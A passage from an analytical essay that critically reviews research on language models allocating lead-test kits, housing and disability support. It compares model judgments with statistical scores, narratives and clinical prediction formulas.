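They also criticise the models for citing outdated figures when newer ones were available. They may well be right, but they don't list the figures, and their own benchmark was not always current. By the time of the study, for example, the agency in Washington had produced a report on fiscal 2023, which it used to plan its outreach.

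Some apparent errors may come from where the official area boundaries fall. The local news site Bklyner's *Kids in These Neighborhoods Are Way More Likely to Be Exposed* reports that Borough Park and "Greenpoint" had the most children with high lead levels in the city's data, but that "Greenpoint" included much of Williamsburg. Both ChatGPT modes chose Williamsburg–Bushwick, which counted as a miss. A model could correctly identify children in Williamsburg as at risk and still pick the wrong official area.

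### What the prompt asked for

The models were never given the Priority Score or its weights. The four considerations in the prompt don't quite correspond to the formula's three indicators. The prompt referred to the *number* of untested children, while the formula uses the *percentage*. A large neighbourhood where 30% of children are untested can have many more untested children than a small one where 60% are, so a model that followed the prompt exactly could disagree with the formula for that reason alone.

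The prompt also listed "historical lead exposure prevalence" and the usual rate of elevated results per 1,000 tests as separate items, although Afane and colleagues define prevalence as that rate. It described public insurance as "a strong indicator of community vulnerability" but did not specify how much weight to give it.

That last phrase could explain some of the models' choices in New York. All three of Gemini's choices were in the Bronx, the city's poorest borough, and two other configurations chose Hunts Point–Mott Haven, also in the Bronx. Afane and colleagues say this area has very low lead prevalence compared with the top-priority areas. A model that treated insurance as a strong sign of lead risk would favour such places.

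Poverty is a poor basis for choosing among New York's less wealthy neighbourhoods. According to the New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene, the rate in 2023 was only slightly higher in high-poverty areas (24.2 per 1,000) than in areas of moderate poverty (22.2). Children in public housing had a rate of 14.3, compared with 22.1 in private housing, probably because the public buildings are newer. A model that inferred old paint from poverty would misjudge those buildings, even if it had never read an alarming article about lead.

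### Did narratives override the numbers?

Afane and colleagues say that narratives overrode the quantitative indicators, but their study establishes none of the four conditions for an override. The models had to look up the indicator values themselves, and the researchers published no record of which values each model found. If Gemini never found the results for Borough Park, it could not have overridden them. The researchers also don't report checking whether the models correctly interpreted the figures they did find. It is also unclear what would count as a departure, because the prompt listed four considerations without weights and gave no rule for turning them into an allocation of kits.

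The study had no version of the task without narratives, so it could not run the most important test, which is whether the departure shrinks when the narrative is removed. The researchers base their explanation on their reading of the models' reports, but they don't count or quote the unsupported articles in those reports, so a reader cannot tell whether these articles appeared mainly in the reports with mistakes. A report can also cite an article that did not affect its ranking.

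A model might even contain unfounded assumptions about a neighbourhood before it searches for anything. Nguyen and Lin asked seven models to rate from 1 to 10 how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. They identified each place by its name, its coordinates or both. With coordinates alone, six of the seven models gave nearly the same rating everywhere in Chicago. With names, the ratings varied much more, and every model's ratings tracked recorded violent crime to a moderate degree.

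The names also led the models to stereotype. In Los Angeles, all seven models rated neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents as less safe than their crime rates and incomes would justify. Nguyen and Lin could not tell whether the same was true for Black residents in Chicago, because the share of Black residents and the crime rate are too closely correlated there. Removing the names removed the stereotype, but also the accurate information about crime that the models drew from them.

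The experiment concerned safety at night rather than lead poisoning, and its models did not search the web. But it shows that a model can respond to a place's reputation without being given a story to read. If the same thing happened in the lead-testing study, removing every article would not have fixed it. A researcher could test this by giving the models the same figures under real and invented place names.

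### What remains of the result

None of the five configurations put West Englewood in its top three, although its Priority Score of 9.94 was barely below Englewood's 10. This was the most consistent finding. Afane and colleagues treat it as a failure to weigh the evidence, and it may have been one. But three configurations chose both Englewood and Austin, leaving one place, and missing the top three counts the same whether a neighbourhood ranked fourth or last. The researchers also say that Englewood typically ranked fourth to sixth, which doesn't fit the results for Englewood but would fit if they meant West Englewood. In that case, the models ranked West Englewood only slightly too low.

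Two configurations, Gemini and Claude's deep research mode, left out 20011. This omission is easier to call a mistake, because 20011 was first on the researchers' list and had the most confirmed cases two years later. Both configurations instead gave their largest share of kits to 20032, which had a much lower rate in the later figures.

A health department has good reason to worry about such results, whatever caused them. Afane and colleagues note that the reports often looked detailed and well supported even when the ranking was poor, so an official who read only the report might not notice the poor ranking. The study therefore supports their advice to check a model's recommendations against the data, but it provides much weaker support for their explanation of what went wrong.

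### From a ranking to an allocation

A department could not work out how many kits to send to each neighbourhood from a ranking alone, even a perfect one. Suppose it has 1,000 kits and two neighbourhoods. In the first, 200 children are untested, and 40 in every 1,000 of them have elevated lead. In the second, 2,000 children are untested, and the rate is 20 in 1,000. The second has more undetected cases, 40 compared with 8, so it ranks first by need. But 100 kits would find four cases in the first neighbourhood and only two in the second.

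To find as many cases as possible, the department should send 200 kits to the first neighbourhood, enough for every untested child, and the other 800 to the second, where each kit would find fewer cases on average. This would find 24 cases, compared with 20 if it sent every kit to the neighbourhood with the greater need.

The Priority Score can't produce this plan, because it adds up indicators that ought to be multiplied. The expected number of undetected cases is

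children × share untested × rate among the untested

If every child in a neighbourhood has already been tested, this number is zero and new kits would identify no more cases. A weighted sum could still rank that neighbourhood near the top because of its past results. Calculating this number requires an assumption about the risk to untested children, which may differ from the risk to children whose parents had them tested.

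The study's measure of success ignores the number of kits. In New York, ChatGPT's two modes had one match each, but one sent 425 kits to its first three choices and the other sent 110. The measure also counts every miss equally. Gemini's choices of 20019 and 20032 each counted as one miss. At Washington's 2024 rates, moving its 250 kits from 20019 to 20011 would find about 0.1 more cases, while moving its 255 kits from 20032 to 20011 would find about 1.8 more.

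Ranking households may work better than ranking neighbourhoods. *Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) compared two ways of running door-to-door visits to prevent evictions, either going to the households with the highest predicted risk or working through whole neighbourhoods. Using court records from a medium-sized American city, the paper found that targeting households reached considerably more people at high risk, even though the area was highly segregated and eviction risk was concentrated in certain places. The advantage depends on how visitors' time is spent, since visiting scattered homes can take longer than visiting every home on one street.

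The same approach could plausibly work for lead. In ZIP code 20011, about 987 of every 1,000 children tested in 2024 had no confirmed elevated result, so most kits sent there would find nothing. Afane and colleagues recommend looking within high-risk neighbourhoods for families with young children in homes built before 1978, the year the United States banned lead paint in housing. A department with good building records might find more cases this way than by improving how it ranks neighbourhoods.

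All of this assumes that the aim is to find the most cases, but the prompt did not say so. Claude's extended thinking mode gave 100 kits to each of its first three choices in Chicago, which might reflect uncertainty about the risks or an attempt to be even-handed. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found that small changes in a question can change the standard a model uses. They told each model that it had received some of the items in a treasure divided among four pirates. When they asked whether the share was acceptable, three models whose reasoning they examined tended to check whether it was worth a quarter of the total, or whether another pirate had done better. When they offered a swap, the models looked mainly for whatever would benefit themselves. It is therefore hard to say which answer is wrong when a prompt leaves out the aim of an allocation.

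OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all replaced the models that Afane and colleagues tested with more capable ones, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on them. Newer models are probably better at finding current data, which could remove some of the errors, but they won't necessarily make better judgments about who should get what. The newest model in the pirate study, GPT-5.6-Terra, gave the same answer as a person in the same position 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4-14B, although agreeing with people is not the same as being accurate.

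## Tests in which models are given both scores and text

The models in the lead-testing study had to find their own evidence. Other researchers have put the evidence in the prompt so that every model has the same information, as Meehl's comparison requires.

Experiments that give models both scores and text can test the third premise, that language models, like experts, give a narrative more weight than its predictive value warrants. The experiments described here show whether models prefer words to numbers and whether they distrust formulas, and one measures how consistent a model's answers are. None of them gives a model both a score and a narrative about the same case and then checks its decision against a later outcome.

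### Numbers against words

Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave models numbers and text that contradicted each other. They generated series of risk readings, one a minute on a scale from 0 to 1, and asked models whether the next reading would be above or below 0.5. The models also saw a short summary in words, without figures. One summary described a risk that started elevated, declined gradually and was still high at the end. To create a conflict, the researchers based the summary on a different series, which ended on the other side of 0.5.

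The tests covered seven small models that anyone can download, with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model answered 2,000 cases in each of four settings. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first.

| Setting | What the model saw | Which source was right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain conflict | Readings and a summary for the same period | Sometimes the readings, sometimes the summary |
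| Different dates | An older source and a newer one, both with times | The newer one |
| Damaged source | Readings with half the values missing, or a summary with a note that its data were partly corrupted | The undamaged one |
| Outside forecast | Readings or a summary, plus a forecasting tool's prediction | The readings or summary |

In the plain conflict, all four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models favoured the numbers. Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral's model leaned towards the text, and Google's Gemma 2 was the most balanced. The larger Qwen3 models did not differ consistently from the smaller ones.

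In this setting, nothing in the prompt shows whether the numbers or the summary is right. A model that always followed the numbers would score 100% when they were right and 0% when the summary was right. The results therefore measure which source a model prefers, and neither preference is a mistake in itself.

Llama and Mistral may have favoured the text partly because they read numbers poorly. When they saw only the readings, they did slightly worse than most of the other models. When Carletti's team changed the order and lettering of the answer options, accuracy on the readings alone also shifted by an average of 14 percentage points for Llama and 22 for Mistral, while accuracy on the summaries alone barely changed. If a model reads tables poorly, it is reasonable for it to rely on the summary, and the remedy would be a clearer table or a better model.

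Nearly all the models gave more weight to whatever evidence came last. This effect was strongest for text, while numbers kept much of their influence in either position. An official who pastes an article below a table of scores might therefore get a different allocation from a colleague who pastes it above, whereas a formula gives the same answer in any order.

The models followed the newer source fairly reliably when the dates differed, but they were worse at discounting a source that the prompt marked as damaged. In lead testing, where the best figures are often two years old, a model that favours recent evidence might choose an article from last week over those figures, even though the article contains no measurements.

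However, the summaries in this experiment were measurements put into words, not narratives in that sense. "Risk ended at a high level" states the risk directly, whereas an article about derelict houses only suggests that lead may be present. The experiment shows which format a model relies on when both report the same quantity, but not how much weight the model would give to a narrative.

### Following a forecast that is wrong

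The models did worst in the fourth setting, where the prompt included a prediction of the next value, attributed to an outside tool that had analysed the same observations. The prediction was always on the wrong side of 0.5. In one example, a summary described an asset's risk of financial distress as high and rising, but the tool's prediction was 0.27. Qwen3 and Gemma often followed the prediction. When it came after the observations, they sometimes got almost every case wrong, although they could answer nearly all of the same cases correctly from the observations alone. Llama and Mistral were misled much less often.

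Qwen3 and Gemma kept to a bad prediction despite strong reasons to set it aside. The tool had no information that the models lacked, and a risk that has stayed near 0.9 for a quarter of an hour is unlikely to be 0.27 a minute later. The parole officers and hiring managers made the opposite mistake when they overrode good predictions for weak reasons. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, who were in a position similar to the models', did better because they followed the faulty scores less often than the correct ones.

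The models followed the forecast even when the observations were also numbers, so a bias toward numbers cannot fully explain the result. They may have followed the forecast because it directly answered the question, so they could copy it without working anything out.

The experiment exaggerates the harm this habit would do in practice. The tool was wrong every time, so deferring to it never helped, but a health department would be unlikely to keep a tool with that record. The prompt also gave no information about the tool's past accuracy, which a careful judge would want to know.

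### Trusting experts or algorithms

A second group of researchers did supply a track record. People often trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm does better, a tendency psychologists call **algorithm aversion**. If models had learned this attitude from human writing, they might neglect a score simply because a formula produced it.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, looked for it in two ways. They asked models to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. For six of the tasks, they also showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100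 on which would get the next case right.

In mid-2024, eight models rated the experts as more trustworthy but mostly bet on the algorithm, even when it had the worse record. Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with two versions each of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. This time the ratings were about equal on average, and all six models rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse. They also bet much better than the earlier models. The table shows the share of correct bets by the smaller model in each family on a typical task, converted from the coefficients that Bo and colleagues report.

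| Who had the better record | Correct bets, 2024 | Correct bets, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The human expert | 31% | 93% |
| The algorithm | 78% | 98% |

The difference that remains between experts and algorithms in the 2026 column just misses statistical significance. Larger models did better still.

This test is easy because a model needs only to count which column matches the outcomes more often, with no story to distract it. Still, the newer models show no general distrust of formulas, which removes one reason to expect models to neglect scores. The bias that made the smaller models lose most of their bets when the human was the better predictor had nearly disappeared 18 months later, so evidence from older models, including the small ones in the experiment with risk readings, may be a poor guide to current models.

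### Using base rates

Most scores rest on **base rates**, meaning how common something is in a group. People sometimes neglect a base rate when they hear a vivid detail about an individual. Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested how GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet handle base rates in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, using questions that Banaji and two colleagues had asked people in a 2019 study.

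The model is told that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and it estimates the chance that the man is the doctor. It is then told that one of them, say the woman, recently performed surgery, and it estimates the chance again. It also estimates what share of female doctors and what share of female nurses perform surgery. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can then be used to calculate what the second estimate should have been, given the model's other estimates. Both models' second estimates were close to the calculated value, as people's had been.

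But the question was a weak test of how models use base rates. The models almost always answered that no nurses perform surgery. If so, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, and the base rate no longer matters. People allowed that a few nurses might, so the base rate still mattered. A neighbourhood's score and an article about it are more like two pieces of weak evidence, and we can learn little from the experiment about how a model would balance those.

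In another part of the study, each model answered similar questions about a pilot and a flight attendant. It then rated someone who had said that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who did the same. On scales from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice, the median ratings were 3 or 4 from people, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used rates for men and women in their own answers.

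The charge is partly unfair. If no nurse performs surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and the speaker is wrong. The models' harshness is harder to defend, since Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness every time. A model may calculate with group rates and yet object when somebody bases a decision on them. The objection can also affect how a model allocates money. In another test, the models had imaginary money to share with the speaker. Claude typically gave nothing to someone who made the judgment about surgery and 15 cents to someone who called the man and the woman equally likely to be doctors, while GPT-4o gave about 15 cents to both. Models might object similarly to a score that counts the share of residents on public insurance, although Vitali and Banaji tested only judgments about men and women.

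### Choosing between two households

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used ten pairs of household profiles based on records from homelessness services in St Louis. In each pair, one household would get transitional housing, which is scarce and comes with long-term support, and the other would get a place in an emergency shelter. The profiles were short tables of facts such as income, disability and the number of children. A separate statistical model had labelled each household's risk of returning to homelessness within two years as low, medium or high.

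Eight language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose between the households under four conditions. Each model answered every question ten times.

| What the model had | What it chose |
|---|---|
| The profiles only | Sometimes the higher-risk household and sometimes the lower-risk one, depending on the pair |
| The risk labels only | Steadily one or the other. GPT-3.5 favoured higher risk, and the other seven favoured lower risk |
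| The profiles, after predicting the risk itself | Much the same as with the profiles only |
| The profiles and the risk labels | Closer to its choices with the labels only, for every model but one |

The last condition is the closest to the situation of a nurse who has a score as well as other facts. Adding the label moved nearly all the models towards the choices they had made from the label alone, though Gemini 2.0 Flash moved only slightly. The label should have changed little if the models had been inclined to let case details outweigh a score. The 458 people who took part in the original version of this experiment, in 2022, had responded to the label in much the same way. Neither the models nor the people had a story to read, so the result only shows how they weighed a score against a table of facts.

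It also shows that counting departures from a score can be misleading. Seven of the eight models used the labels very consistently to give the scarce places to households with a better chance of staying housed, a policy some services deliberately follow. To an official who wanted the housing to go to the households at highest risk, these models would seem to have ignored the labels.

### Ranking real households

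The second experiment by Pokharel and colleagues used questionnaire answers from real households that sought help in St Louis between 2021 and 2024. The city had scored these households with VI-SPDAT, which adds up points for answers about health, housing history and similar matters. It had also used the Risk/Medical Frailty Score.

The models saw the answers but not the scores, so they could not override the scores. The design comes close to testing Meehl's original question, because a model and a formula combined much the same answers in different ways.

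The answers were confidential, so the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers. These were a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion, both far smaller than the leading models of the time. Each model compared about 40% of the possible pairs of households, or roughly 21,000 pairs for the single adults, and the researchers turned its choices into a ranking. They then repeated the procedure.

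| Group | Households | Correlation between Llama's two rankings | Correlation between DeepSeek's two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Both models were very inconsistent. Each single adult took part in about 130 comparisons per run, which should have averaged out most of the chance in any one answer. If the two rankings still correlated at only 0.25, Llama must often have chosen between two households almost at random.

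Pokharel's team also estimated which answers most influenced each ranking, and the lists hardly overlapped. When Llama ranked the families, sleeping in a car had the largest positive weight among the most influential answers in one run and a slightly negative weight in the other. Some of the most influential answers were blank because the household had refused the question or nobody had recorded a reply.

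### What a noisy ranking can be worth

Inconsistency like this limits how accurate a ranking can be, even if the model understands the problem well, because part of each ranking is random. The rest is the same in every run. Only this steady part can make rankings agree, so if two runs correlate at *r*, it accounts for a share *r* of the variation in each.

The correlation between a single run and its own steady part is then √*r*. The random part is unrelated to later events, so it cannot help predict an outcome. A single run therefore cannot be expected to correlate with any outcome at more than √*r*. If *r* is 0.2, the limit is about 0.45.

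Averaging several runs raises the ceiling, because the steady part stays the same while the random parts partly cancel. With *k* runs, the random variation shrinks to 1/*k* of its former size, and the correlation between two such averages is

*r*ₖ = *k* · *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

For ten runs and an *r* of 0.2, this comes to 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71.

| Correlation between two single runs | Ceiling for one run | Correlation between two averages of ten runs | Ceiling for an average of ten |
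|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The actual correlation with later homelessness can be lower than the ceiling. Suppose *r* is 0.2 and the steady part of the ranking would correlate 0.6 with later homelessness. One run would then correlate about 0.27 with later homelessness, and an average of ten runs about 0.51. If the steady part were unrelated to later homelessness, averaging more runs would not improve the prediction. Averaging ten runs would also take about 210,000 comparisons for the single adults alone.

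Because the researchers put the same cases to each model twice, their figures measure inconsistency more directly than *R*ₛ in the lens-model equation does.

### Disagreement with the official scores

The models' rankings correlated weakly with the official ones, from −0.20 to 0.22 for VI-SPDAT and from −0.03 to 0.16 for the frailty score. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models failed to capture the idea of vulnerability behind these systems.

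Llama's correlation with VI-SPDAT was negative in both runs for all three groups, though noise partly obscures the relationship. Dividing each group's average correlation by Llama's ceiling gives a rough estimate of how the consistent part of its answers relates to the official score. The result is close to −0.37 for each group, so Llama seems to have had a modest tendency to rank households in the opposite order from VI-SPDAT, despite the randomness in its answers.

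The prompt may explain this. The researchers asked which household to prioritise for transitional housing, but read each choice as a judgment of who was more vulnerable. Like most of the models in the first experiment, Llama may have favoured households that seemed more likely to do well. It may also have misread the questionnaire, where some questions contain a negative, such as whether the person is *not* taking prescribed medication.

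The official scores are a doubtful standard for judging the models. More than a thousand communities in North America have used VI-SPDAT, but critics cited by Pokharel's team say it is biased against some groups and oversimplifies complicated needs. It also relies on what people are willing to report about themselves in a short interview. By 2022, researchers were already writing about how to allocate services after its withdrawal. As with the Priority Score for lead testing, a model's answer that differs from the score is not necessarily wrong.

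The researchers therefore also tested how well the scores and the models predicted whether caseworkers had given a household intensive help. For single adults, VI-SPDAT scores had an AUC of about 0.69, compared with 0.62 for Llama and 0.52 for DeepSeek. For families and young people, neither the scores nor the models did much better than chance, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57.

Even for single adults, the formula did not clearly do better. Only 68 of them received intensive help, and the margins of error for VI-SPDAT and Llama overlap. The official scores also had an advantage in predicting caseworkers' decisions, because caseworkers were supposed to take those scores into account. Many decisions depended on which homes happened to be free that week.

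Above all, a caseworker's decision does not show who needed help or who benefited, so it is not a criterion in Meehl's sense. In earlier research, three of the same authors found that caseworkers using their discretion sometimes chose less vulnerable households that gained more from intensive support. Comparing the models with the formula properly would require data on who became homeless again and what difference the housing made.

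### Vivid details in disability cases

The models in the St Louis ranking were weak even by 2025 standards. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, August 2026) tested much stronger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It compared seven models with 18 physicians and 17 psychologists on decisions like those of Poland's disability boards. The models and the professionals read invented descriptions of people with conditions such as autism or dyslexia. They rated how well each person functioned, from 1 to 5, and decided whether the person needed constant or long-term care, which can entitle a family to substantial support.

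Every case came in two versions with the same relevant facts. In some cases, one version spread the person's difficulties evenly through the text, and the other put them all at the beginning. In others, the text stayed the same but the photograph changed from a person who looked calm or happy to one who looked distressed. A judge who overrates vivid material would be expected to grant more support when the photograph shows distress.

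Neither change had a significant effect on the experts or the models. This is the most relevant result here for recent frontier models, and it counts against the idea that anything emotive in a file will sway them. But the evidence is modest, because the study used seven models with three runs each, and Wodziński's team acknowledge that the changes may have been too subtle to affect anyone. The file also contained no score, so the study could not test whether vivid material would outweigh one.

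Wodziński and colleagues put more stress on their finding that, among both experts and models, ratings of functioning had no significant relation to decisions about support. They describe this as a lack of consistency. Their analysis seems to compare each judge's ratings with the number of times that judge granted support. If so, it cannot show whether the judge was inconsistent from case to case. For example, two judges might give identical ratings and each grant support to exactly the people they rate lowest. If one sets the cutoff at a rating of 1 and the other at 2, their totals would still differ.

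The judges differed most clearly in how they interpreted the law. On average, psychologists granted support in 5.35 out of ten cases and physicians in 3.67, although the two professions rated functioning similarly. In interviews, most physicians took "basic life needs" to mean things like eating, dressing and moving about, while most psychologists also included communication and relationships. The models' definitions were closer to the physicians', and so was their average of 3.57 grants. However, the counts are hard to compare because each model judged both versions of every case and each expert judged only one.

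A board that takes the psychologists' view would find that the models refuse too many people. To fix this, the board would have to tell the models which needs count. Improving the arithmetic or removing the photographs would not be enough.

### What models aim for when they allocate

A model's allocations can serve a different aim from a formula's even when the prompt contains only numbers. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, asked three models to divide objects "fairly" among several people, and told them how much each person valued each object. They ran tens of thousands of cases and scored the results in two ways. The first score is the total value that people received, as a share of the highest total possible. The second measures freedom from envy, and reaches 100% if nobody would prefer another person's bundle after one object was removed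 from it.

| | Total value | Freedom from envy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| A standard fair-division algorithm | 86% | 100% |

Some people in these cases valued almost everything more highly than the others did. Giving each object to whoever valued it most therefore produced a high total value but left the others with very little. The models strongly tended to divide things this way, even though the prompt asked for fairness. The type of object hardly affected this tendency, whether the models were dividing unnamed objects, a dead parent's heirlooms or a company's machines.

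Defining the envy criterion in the prompt helped a little. Stating it as a mathematical problem, with no mention of fairness or of dividing goods, worked better for GPT-4o and Gemini, but Claude still favoured the total. Cookson and colleagues suggest that the word "fair" leads a model to mix its own notions of fairness with the criterion in the prompt. If so, a health department would do better to write "maximise the expected number of cases found" or "send at least 50 kits to every neighbourhood", and to leave out any appeal to fairness or vulnerability.

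A larger comparison, *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It had 20 models distribute tasks among recipients who differed in how productively they would use them. Most models prioritized total productivity and accepted considerable inequality. A model's place on popular rankings of general ability was a poor predictor of how well it allocated tasks.

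Shi and colleagues also found that common persuasion techniques easily changed the allocations. Of all these results, this one most supports the worry about narratives, since persuasion can change a decision without adding any new measurement. But an argument addressed to the model is different from an article that merely describes a place. The model may treat the argument as an instruction from the person it is supposed to help, and its developers trained it to follow instructions.

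### When models favour text

Two small models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral's with 7 billion, showed the clearest preference for text. They favoured it when words and numbers gave contradictory reports of the same risk, probably in part because they handled the numbers badly. Most of the other small models also gave text more weight when it came last in the prompt or described a more recent period. The Qwen3 models favoured numbers, and they and Gemma would follow a single forecast even when all the other information in the prompt contradicted it.

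There is little evidence that larger models have a general preference between scores and text. Most of the eight models that chose between households moved towards a risk label when given one. The 2025 models bet on whichever predictor had the better record, and distressing photographs did not noticeably change the decisions of GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries. Persuasion did change allocations, so text can have a large effect when it is written to argue for a particular choice.

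The third premise is therefore too broad. Whether a model overrates text depends on the model, how well it reads the figures, where the text appears and whether the text argues for something. An official cannot assume that a model will favour an alarming article over a score, or the reverse. She would have to test the model she means to use with her own scores and randomly assigned articles, and repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model.

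## Whether a language model is a clinician or a formula

The third premise also assumes that a language model should be classed with the experts. But a model is a computer program, and the older research classed programs as formulas. If models belong with the formulas, the same record seems to predict that they will do well.

### The old categories

Recht points out that Meehl deliberately left the definition of clinical judgment vague. Grove's team needed a more precise definition for their meta-analysis, so they counted a method as mechanical only if it was perfectly reproducible. Even programs that imitate expert judges were mechanical under this definition.

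The case for calling a language model a formula is that it only calculates. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) compares it to logistic regression, a common formula that turns a weighted sum of indicators into a probability. A language model's last step is a similar calculation, which gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Its indicators are patterns it has detected in the text so far. Its weights come from training and stay the same until the developer changes them.

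Researchers can also extract an ordinary formula from a model, much as Goldberg did with his psychologists. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) fitted a weighted sum of 19 risk factors to GPT-4's answers about stroke. On British health records, the formula ranked people by risk about as well as the Framingham stroke profile, an established medical score. Its C-index, a relative of the AUC that accounts for when each stroke happened, was 0.711, against 0.712 for Framingham. Formulas extracted from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had different weights but did equally well, as we would expect from Dawes's work on rough weights.

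One reason to call a language model a clinician is that none of its billions of weights is the weight for peeling paint, so nobody can state how much that factor counts. Its developers also fitted those weights to past text, whereas an actuarial rule is fitted to past outcomes. The model may therefore be good at predicting what a journalist would write about Riverbank, even if nobody has compared its answers with Riverbank's blood tests. Unlike a formula, it can also change its answer when someone rewords the question.

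### Why fixed settings are not enough

A model usually picks each word at random, using the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called the **temperature**, *T*, controls how random the choice is. If the model gives word *i* a raw score of *z*ᵢ, the probability of picking that word is

*P*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a health department asks whether Riverbank is high-risk, and at a temperature of 1 the model outputs "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. At 0.7, "yes" rises to 64%. As the temperature approaches 0, "yes" approaches 100%, so at 0 the software takes the word with the highest score.

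Suppose someone rewords the question without changing its meaning, and the probability of "yes" at a temperature of 1 falls to 45%. In 100 answers, the department would get about 45 yeses instead of 60 at that temperature, and none instead of 100 at a temperature of 0. Fixed settings remove variation between identical requests, but they can magnify the effect of wording.

Recent models are fairly consistent when given the same case twice. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* tested three models on 234 cases twice, 30 days apart, and they gave the same answer 94% to 97% of the time. They also made consistent mistakes, recognising only about 30% of the cases in one legal category.

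Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, measured how ratings of the same case change with the method of asking. Lin made 880 "raters" by combining 11 openly available models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules. Each rated the depression of 189 people from interviews, and Lin compared the ratings with the people's own answers to a standard questionnaire.

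The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people being scored accounted for only 10.5%. Changing the lettering of the answers so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all" changed the share of people flagged as depressed by a median of 21 percentage points. Running one model in compressed form with different software changed a median of 21% of its decisions.

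Some of these raters were more lenient than others, which would not matter if a clinic had a fixed number of places to fill. Lin therefore had each rater select the same number of people. Even among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two raters typically disagreed on 30% of the people they selected. Lin's larger models ranked people better, so the strongest current models may disagree less, but a clinic would have to check this.

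### What matters whatever the label

If a department fixes the model's version, prompt and settings, the model is mechanical, or very nearly so, by Grove's test. But people usually think of a mechanical rule as explicit as well as repeatable. In Meehl's day the two went together, because a clerk could repeat a calculation only if someone had written it down. A language model can be repeatable even though nobody can read its rule. Each new prompt also makes a new rule, so ten officials who write their own prompts may disagree about Riverbank as much as ten nurses would.

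We learn little about a language model's accuracy by classing it as a clinician or a formula. A rule that ranks neighbourhoods alphabetically is perfectly reproducible, but it is useless for prediction. A model will share the advantages of the formulas in Grove's studies only if its answers remain stable when irrelevant details change and track the outcome when relevant details change.

A language model fitted to outcomes is an actuarial rule, except that people cannot readily read the rule. Fitting can greatly improve a model's predictions. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* compared models on five hospital prediction tasks. Without fitting, GPT-4o had an average AUC of 0.60 and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, had 0.73. A version of Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters reached 0.72 after fitting. Lang1, a model of the same size, reached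 0.85 after fitting, so its lead over Llama must have come from something else, such as its earlier training.

A little outcome data can help even without retraining. Lin used 40 people with known questionnaire results to reset each rater's cut-off so that the rater flagged about the right share of people. Average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% of people to 20%. Some disagreement remained because a new cut-off doesn't change the order in which a rater ranks people.

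A department with no outcome data can at least reword its prompt and see whether the answers change. In Lin's data, raters whose answers stayed stable after rewording tended to be more accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how well a rater's scores for different symptoms fitted together.

### Letting the model judge the whole case

A department can use a language model in at least three ways. The simplest is to give the model the whole file and ask for a prediction, as one would ask the nurse. Several research teams have compared such predictions with those of statistical models on the same hospital records.

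Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both at temperature 0, with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees fitted to past cases. They used 1,500 records from each of two datasets, one to predict which patients would go home within a day and the other to predict which would need intensive care. The trees predicted much more accurately. On the first task, GPT-4's probabilities had a Brier score of 0.251, which is no better than giving every patient a 50% chance.

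Those models are now old. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, including GPT-5, against conventional models on tables of measurements and on doctors' notes. The table gives the AUC for the better of Brown's two language models and for the best models in *ClinicRealm*.

| Study | Prediction | Evidence | Language model, not fitted | Model fitted to past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
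| Brown and colleagues | Discharge within a day | Table | 0.63 (GPT-4) | 0.85 |
| Brown and colleagues | Intensive care within a day | Table | 0.60 (GPT-4) | 0.89 |
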